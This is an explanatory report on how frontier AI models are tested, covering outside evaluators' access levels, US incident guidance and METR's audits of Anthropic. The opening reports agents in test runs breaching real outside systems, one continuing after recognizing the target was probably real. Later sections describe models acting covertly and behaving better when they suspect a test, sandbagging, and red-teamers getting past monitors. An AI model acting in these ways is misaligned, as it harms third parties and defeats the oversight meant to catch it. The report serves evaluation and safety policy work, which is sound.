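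Only six runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a breach. Developers run so many tests that even very rare failures can harm someone. This rate is a poor guide to other tests, though, because four of the six runs came from a single exercise. The failures were also hard to notice. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest one, and the two affected organizations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either.

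Anthropic had run the tests without its usual protections against misuse, which it says would have blocked the behaviour. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had told the models that they were in a simulation. Its evidence for this is mixed, because the internal research model stopped once it realized that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that it was probably attacking a real system.

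The test environments belonged to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Using outside testers therefore adds another place where containment has to work. Anthropic concludes that evaluating a model without its usual safeguards is safe only with adequate containment, and that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system running its models.

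More cases followed. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party. He puts the true number of incidents above 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells security services.

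### Federal guidance for testers

The US government responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with CAISSI, NIST's testing centre. Its full title refers to "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

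NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or controls its operator has set. Actions directed by an outside attacker do not count. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the guidance is particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Testers reduce safeguards on unreleased agents when they want to find out the most a model can do.

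National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices in detail. Before a test or training run, the operator should assess the risks and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied with them. The operator should give agents no more access than the task requires, and assume that they will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. Outside auditors should check the precautions. During the run, the operator should watch what agents do and how they reason, and keep the monitoring systems out of their reach.

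If an incident occurs, the operator should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including weights and checkpoints where an investigation needs them. It should confirm that containment and monitoring work before restarting. It should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The operator should then notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, meet any legal duty to report, and share information voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA. The agencies also encourage public disclosure where appropriate.

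Several of these practices address what went wrong in July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests before the people in charge understood what agents had been doing since May, and it ran them without the monitoring it already had. A developer that followed the guidance would have had to confirm that its monitors worked before restarting. Even so, the company's own leaders decide how much risk is acceptable, including risk to organizations that never agreed to take part.

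The Mitiga co-founder objects that the guidance is for companies that run agents and neglects the organizations their agents might attack. This is partly fair, because the guidance tells operators to notify those organizations but offers little to help the organizations protect themselves. The guidance is also voluntary, although National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists further work, including updates to NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and possible new resources for model developers.

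### Earlier testing favours insiders

METR's criticism of release-day testing strengthens one part of the argument for working at the frontier. Anyone can study a model after its public release, at least through an API, but testing it during training requires checkpoints, which only the builder has. The evaluator may also need to test several checkpoints, because a close examination takes weeks and the results can go out of date if training continues in the meantime.

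Testing checkpoints may not be enough either. OpenAI's earliest warnings came from what agents did during training, and a tester who received only a saved checkpoint in June could have missed them. Testers need the records of the training run, including the agents' chains of thought, to find such signs. Developers guard these records closely, and even after the breach, OpenAI limited how many passages of raw reasoning METR could publish.

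All of this favours testers who work inside the company, but they do not have to be the people who build the model. METR examined the internal models of four companies without training any of them, and embedded evaluators can work inside a developer for longer. Being an insider was also not enough at OpenAI, where staff saw some of the warning signs in May but the company failed to act on them in time.

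### Building a model in order to test it

If danger can begin in training, a developer that builds a model to test it creates some of the danger the test is meant to detect. The developer produces weights that someone could steal and runs unevaluated agents that might misbehave. It then removes many of their safeguards to measure what the agents can do.

A test is still worthwhile for a developer that already has the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model carries a 1% chance of serious harm and releasing it untested adds another 4%. Testing adds 0.5% but lets the developer cut the release risk to 1%. The total falls from about 5% to about 2.5%, so the developer should run the test. But if the developer had never built the model, it would have added no risk. The benefit of the test therefore does not by itself justify building the model.

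A developer could reduce the risk from training by testing checkpoints often and stopping at the first sign of danger. This would help only if warning signs appeared early enough and the developer recognized them and acted on them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can guarantee the signs will appear early enough.

The calculation could favour building if the test reduced danger elsewhere. In the example, it would have to lower the risk from other companies' models by more than 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic makes an argument of this kind when it says it hopes evidence from large models will persuade the world to take their dangers seriously. The July breach had some benefit of this sort, because it led Anthropic to find intrusions that had gone unnoticed since April. OpenAI describes the breach as a "warning shot" for the world. But part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had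 not agreed to take part in the test.

OpenAI also expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon have similar capabilities. If it is right, a developer that decides not to build a model prevents less harm than the example suggests, because a similar model will exist anyway. But the risk of building one may grow, since METR expects rogue operations by internal agents to become harder to stop.

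## How much access does a reliable test need?

Outsiders can test a developer's model, as METR did, but how much they find out depends on what the developer lets them see and do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: use of the model itself, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3.

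The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define what that means in practice. It mentions three possible standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation and that meeting one of these standards does not guarantee compliance.

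### Three levels of access

**AL1** is black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot look inside the model. The tester still gets much more than a customer does. The developer provides checkpoints, the raw chain of thought and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The tester can switch off the input and output filters. The developer also explains which hazardous topics the training data covered, the model's standing instructions and its safeguards. The tester gets at least 20 business days.

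With this access, a tester is less likely to mistake a refusal for an inability, and can find obvious dangers before the public does. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. They equate it with best practice and, partly by inference, consider it the minimum under the Code. The Code requires companies to give outsiders the least safeguarded version of a model and its chains of thought for monitoring after release, and Charnock and colleagues reason that the same should apply before release because the security risks are similar. Companies have not always met even this level. For example, outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

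**AL2** is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings. The tester can fine-tune the model (train it further) on any data, change how it picks its next word, and see both the probability it assigned to each word it produced and how the safety filters rated each message. The developer describes its test methods in detail and discloses the tools and settings the model will run with. This level reduces the risk that weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate a model, makes estimates more precise, and helps testers aim attacks at weak points in the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and equate it with the state of the art.

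**AL3** is white-box access. The tester can read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The tester can also use gradients, which show how a small change in one part would affect the output, and can fine-tune the model towards any goal that can be written as a formula. The developer provides full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and its rules for employees' access to the model, and gives the tester more than 20 business days. This access can reveal abilities and hidden behaviours that no prompt brings out, and the tester can check the developer's claims against its records. Charnock and colleagues place AL3 under the Code's "more innovative" processes because it goes beyond the state of the art. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer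 keeps private.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Companies had already offered fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over some settings, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. These precedents are encouraging, but they come from different companies and years, and giving one tester all of this access to an unreleased model would be a bigger step.

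### Versions with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain why testers need access to a model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. Testing the unprotected version helps estimate what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while testing the protected version shows how well the safeguards work. A developer might safely sell API access to a model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, but should not publish its weights. If a model refuses poorly but has no dangerous abilities, it may be harmless now, but the developer needs better safeguards before building something stronger.

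Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. On about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. The researchers then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them and the other three with 10 to 15%. Since o1 was similar to GPT-4o in ability but to Claude and Gemini in refusals, a tester would have needed both results to distinguish it from the other three. The differences in compliance among o1, Claude and Gemini mean little, because 10 to 15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers.

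The researchers had no unprotected versions of these models, so they estimated ability with questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. This works for chemistry knowledge, but it is much harder to find a mild substitute for carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish.

Testers also need to check that an "unprotected" model really is unprotected. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions without saying how often they refused. When a developer trains a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, no unprotected version exists unless the developer makes one specially.

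### Fine-tuning

Removing a model's refusals is not enough to bring out its full ability. Companies rarely test versions with extra training in a dangerous skill, but an outside tester with AL2 access could train such a version.

Testers' ability to fine-tune a model matters even more when customers can fine-tune it too. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google let users fine-tune Gemini 1.5 models without restricting the training data, which made it trivial to remove the safeguards. A tester who couldn't fine-tune those models would have assessed a safer product than the one Google sold.

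### Models that recognize a test

A chain of thought can help a tester tell whether a model failed at a task, refused it or deliberately underperformed. It can also reveal evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it can pass every test and still cause harm in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote during testing that they might be in a test. Apollo, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, produced this policy paper with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

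A model may write that it suspects a test without that suspicion changing what it does, so Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted its covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. When they removed the passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Both changes are what one would expect if the model held back when it suspected a test. If 24.2% is closer to how o3 behaves in real use, a tester who saw only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half. It may not be, because a model with edited reasoning is also in an unusual situation. Either way, the experiment required more than black-box access, because the researchers had to change the model's reasoning partway through.

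Reading chains of thought also misses suspicions that a model does not write down. Anthropic looked for these in Mythos Preview using probes, which are simple detectors for particular patterns in a model's activations, and a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo reports that Anthropic found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. With a later translation method, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases, even though the model never mentioned a test. The 6.5% and 16% figures do not show a trend, because the methods differ. Some of these detections may also be false, since there is no independent record of what a model recognized.

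Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This is stronger evidence than a detector alone provides, because changing the patterns changed the behaviour. Apollo wants developers that use such a method in their own tests to offer outside evaluators an equivalent. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a developer's internal testers, unless the developer can show they don't need it.

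### Evidence for looking inside

Casper and colleagues made the argument for white-box access in 2024, before these experiments, saying that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and the choice of inputs reflects what the tester already expects to find. Charnock and colleagues cite the same work as finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

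More direct evidence came in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that Che and colleagues altered models' weights and activations and uncovered harmful abilities that tests using only inputs and outputs had missed. Charnock and colleagues also cite Taylor and colleagues for the more tentative claim that probes may help detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. A tester who misses sandbagging may call a dangerous model safe, so even a partly reliable detector would be useful.

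This evidence supports using white-box access alongside ordinary tests, but there are reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues say that white-box methods have proved most useful on open models, and a method that works on those may need adapting for a larger closed one. Many of the people who recommend deeper access work together. Casper co-authored the access levels, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. Apollo says that activations are harder to suppress through training than written reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much harder.

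### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and sees no harmful act. If the agent acts harmfully with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful acts in a million similar uses. The tester would need about 30,000 runs without a harmful act to lower the limit to one in 10,000, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

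In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. If every run had carried that risk, a tester who made 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing one. But most of the breaches came from a single exercise, so choosing the right tasks could have helped more than adding runs.

Deeper access sometimes reduces the number of runs a test needs. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when the answer starts with a certain word, and it picks that word one time in 1,000. A tester who collects 300 answers has a 74% chance of never seeing the word. A tester who can read the model's word probabilities would see its 0.1% probability immediately. Reading probabilities works for short answers but much less well for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because the harmful act may depend on a long series of choices.

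The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If a model detects the tests and behaves more safely during them, 30,000 runs will only estimate its test behavior more precisely. A tester therefore needs enough computing power and time for many runs, and a way to check for evaluation awareness.

### Checking a developer's work

Some outside assessments involve no new tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, which are frontier developers, use outside assessors. An assessor may confirm the developer's own work, test the model with independent methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

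Confirming the developer's work can mean repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. Repeating a test requires an almost identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Reviewing the design requires documents but not necessarily the model. A reviewer might ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. Checking the conclusions requires the developer's risk analysis, its evidence and the thresholds it used.

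The forum says independent tests may need only a representative version of the model and existing documentation, though a version with limited safety training may help. Testers who attack the safeguards need a version with those safeguards in place, and they benefit from knowing which weaknesses the company has already found.

More access to the model therefore cannot always replace access to documents. A tester with full white-box access might measure a model's abilities well and still not know that the company ignored its own release threshold. A reviewer with every document but no access to the model could notice this, but might miss a programming error in the tests. The forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information they need. This protects secrets, but if the developer alone sets the minimum, the developer also controls what the assessor can discover.

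Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to tell the public how much an assessment can establish. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" cover the company as well as the model:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
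| AAL-2 | Months | Careless safety practices; favourable results that the company has selected | Problems in areas that auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous access | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

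Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice in January 2026 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. They thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they also see samples of logs and records of past incidents, and interview staff from different teams. Such records might have helped an auditor notice the warning signs at OpenAI before the July 2026 breach. An auditor who only sent prompts to the finished model would probably have missed them.

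### Leaks and theft

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A tester could leak a model's secrets, have a password stolen or misuse an unprotected version. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google, which supported the project, is a developer with an interest in how much access outsiders get, though RUSI says the views are not necessarily Google's.

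Their matrix covers closed models and third-party evaluators but not government regulators. "High" means that a type of access is a primary way to carry out an attack, and "medium" that it makes the attack meaningfully easier. A dash means that the matrix gives no rating. Part of it looks like this:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Reconstructing its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
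|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

Even prompt-only access carries some risk, because someone can send huge numbers of prompts and train a copy of the model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. They describe all the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

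This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' view that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, since AL2 includes fine-tuning and the matrix counts that as a change to the model's internals. But the matrix puts fine-tuning in the same row as full control over the weights, which is far more dangerous. It also rates access before any controls are applied. If a tester fine-tunes a separate copy through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the version customers use does not change. The main remaining danger is that the tester, or someone who steals the tester's password, uses the altered copy to cause harm.

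Hurel and colleagues propose controls for each risk. Developers can keep the weights in secure enclaves, which are parts of a computer that others cannot read, and provide test environments that block exports. They can isolate fine-tuning, log each session and make passwords expire automatically. Evaluators can undergo security screening, train their staff, and agree to destroy data and report breaches. Contracts can set these duties and end access on a fixed date.

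The way testers get access to a model affects the risk of leaks. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Researchers working through an API would not have had the weights to leak. Even through an API, though, testers can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues.

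Some of the stronger controls are not ready for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system of secure enclaves that protects both sides, but only with small models not in commercial use. Until such systems work with large models, evaluators who need white-box access may have to work at the developer's offices or on devices it controls. That protects the weights, but it could let the developer watch the tests and train later models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also keep the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

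### Does the tester need to have trained the model?

None of the three access levels requires the tester to have trained the model from scratch. The developer can give an outsider access to prompts, chains of thought, checkpoints and unprotected versions by changing permissions or making another version. Fine-tuning and white-box tests require only the weights or an interface to them.

Research on open models is the best evidence for this. Bowen and colleagues made their own unprotected versions of models from Meta's Llama 3 family, fine-tuning them so that they refused far less often but kept their scores on the chemistry questions. Much of the evidence for white-box methods also comes from open models, which anyone with enough computing power can examine.

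Documents are a harder case, because only the company that trained the model has the complete records. Its staff may also know things that nobody wrote down. But the company can share the records and let evaluators interview the staff, as Brundage and colleagues propose. An outsider would need longer than an employee to understand the records, which is one reason 20 business days may be too short for AL3.

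An experiment on the training itself comes closest to being an exception. To learn whether a certain set of documents gave a model a dangerous ability, someone might have to retrain it without them, which takes the developer's data and a great deal of computing power. But a tester usually doesn't need this experiment to establish that the model has the ability.

A company that tests a model it built has one clear advantage, which is that it knows whether the records are complete and whether the model under test is the one it plans to release. An outsider has to trust the company on both points or verify them, and Brundage and colleagues do not expect auditors to be able to rule out serious deception until AAL-4. But if a company tests its own model to avoid this problem, everyone else still has to trust the company about the result.

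## What have independent evaluators achieved with access granted by developers?

Independent evaluators can reduce the need to trust a developer about its own tests, but only as far as the developer gives them access. METR has depended on developers' consent for its access since 2023, and that access has grown a great deal.

### Informal access

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the team in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The team evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023 and became a separate organization later that year.

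ARC did not have enough access to reach a verdict on GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats the caveat that reliably judging the risks of the GPT-4 that OpenAI launched would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

METR had tried out some informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which had given it computing credits and some non-public access, but it had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. Some people came to believe that it officially oversaw the big developers and would warn the public about anything alarming, which METR denied.

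In 2024 people at METR and Anthropic disagreed about what was limiting outside audits. Those at Anthropic thought no outside organization could yet carry out a proper audit, while those at METR thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity or expertise. For instance, a company could ask METR to comment on a draft evaluation plan or let one METR employee observe its procedures, and neither would take much of METR's time.

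METR had the better case on these small tasks, because a shortage of experts doesn't justify turning away the few available. A full audit was harder because it would have needed more people than METR had. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, had committed about $38 million to a joint project of RAND and METR. The plan included pre-deployment evaluations of each new generation of frontier models. This funding for extra capacity came two years before any developer offered METR access like an employee's.

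### Reviewing a developer's own argument

METR also began to review developers' arguments that their models are safe. An early example is its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little "sabotage risk", the risk that a model takes harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and relied on three general claims: the models were unreliable at highly complex tasks, they could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and they were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

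Anthropic gave METR the full report, the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds, and a draft critique by one of its own teams. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. It interviewed key employees and asked for more detail on several points, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

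METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this was unlikely, and not very dangerous given the model's limited abilities. METR's feedback also led Anthropic to improve its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

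Almost all of the non-public evidence came from Anthropic. METR could find flaws in the company's reasoning, but it could not be sure that the company had shown it everything. The question about whistleblowers was a sensible way to look for hidden problems, but METR had to rely on Anthropic to answer it truthfully.

METR (2026) did similar work in March on Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Opus 4.6. In May, METR was much more critical of the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field, but METR found that the section did not adequately support this.

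Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

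METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR did not need to run the model again to make these criticisms, and people who read only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known how weak the support for it was.

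METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In March, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses. These results are concrete because a company can fix a weakness once someone has shown it how to get past the monitor.

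### The promises of autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, the leading companies promised evaluators much more access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he also called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would follow, and spoke of "employee-like access".

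Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can back out of its commitments without breaking the law.

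The companies and the evaluators still had to settle who would control publication. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The dispute is hard to resolve because the same technical details can be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging a model's risks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

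| Tier | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | Can they contest redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | No such right reported |
| 2 | More information | Findings, without approval | Yes, in public |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Findings, on terms similar to tier 2 | Yes, in public |

METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. Anthropic gave six METR staff work laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and encouraged its own employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports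 that these may cover only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of architecture. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

SecureBio, in tier 1, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. At present, if SecureBio published nothing, the public could not tell whether it had found nothing of interest or Anthropic had not approved publication.

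Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily, whereas the law requires banks to admit inspectors they did not choose. The arrangement is still firmer than METR's early-2026 pilot, from which a company could withdraw in secret.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic is speeding up

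METR's most substantial result at Anthropic came from a separate project that began before these promises. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, and METR published the findings on 5 November. If models help to build better models, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly and leave testers little time to respond.

According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the report in German, Anthropic gave METR, besides finished models, measurements from the main stages of training and data on how much computing power each area used. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's analyses of its own acceleration and its forecasts for future models, and it interviewed the staff responsible.

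METR's clearest measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before).

The index was rising an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

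According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had already reported a lower acceleration, 1.7 times, and METR attributes the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Adding recent models raises the estimate if they score above the line fitted to the earlier ones.

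The step from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 lies well within METR's interval. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out one explanation, that there was a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He points out that the public models alone are consistent with that explanation. If he is right, outsiders could not have ruled it out by testing released models, however carefully.

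A rising benchmark score does not show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Staff told METR that the models mostly helped human researchers and did little of the work entirely on their own, although there were signs that this would change soon.

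In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because a company does not move 12 times faster when each employee finishes some tasks 12 times faster. METR had criticized Anthropic in May for relying too much on a survey, and it avoided the same mistake here.

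Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to read the evidence. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. But further automation could make progress even faster. METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that was likely to stop progress over the next year, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got new information.

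METR also published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. The company had said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which saw both the public report and a private version, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who read her colleagues' findings, personally thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

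This was a broader exercise than pre-deployment testing. METR was studying a company's rate of progress, which no test of one model could have measured because it depends on a series of models and on how people use them. METR did need information about the newest models, which it got from the company that had built them.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR could publish its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done this, and it added a table describing, as far as it was allowed, which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

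Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

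The safety reason for the redactions has some force. If rapid acceleration is dangerous, a detailed account of how to achieve it could be dangerous too. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival and how much would only have embarrassed or inconvenienced Anthropic.

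The redactions in METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report were much less of a problem. They were small, METR thought they were justified on balance, and Anthropic summarized the most important missing details when METR asked. The November report concerned the process of making models better, and the most useful evidence about that process would also help competitors the most. Evaluators can therefore get much deeper access and still be able to publish less evidence.

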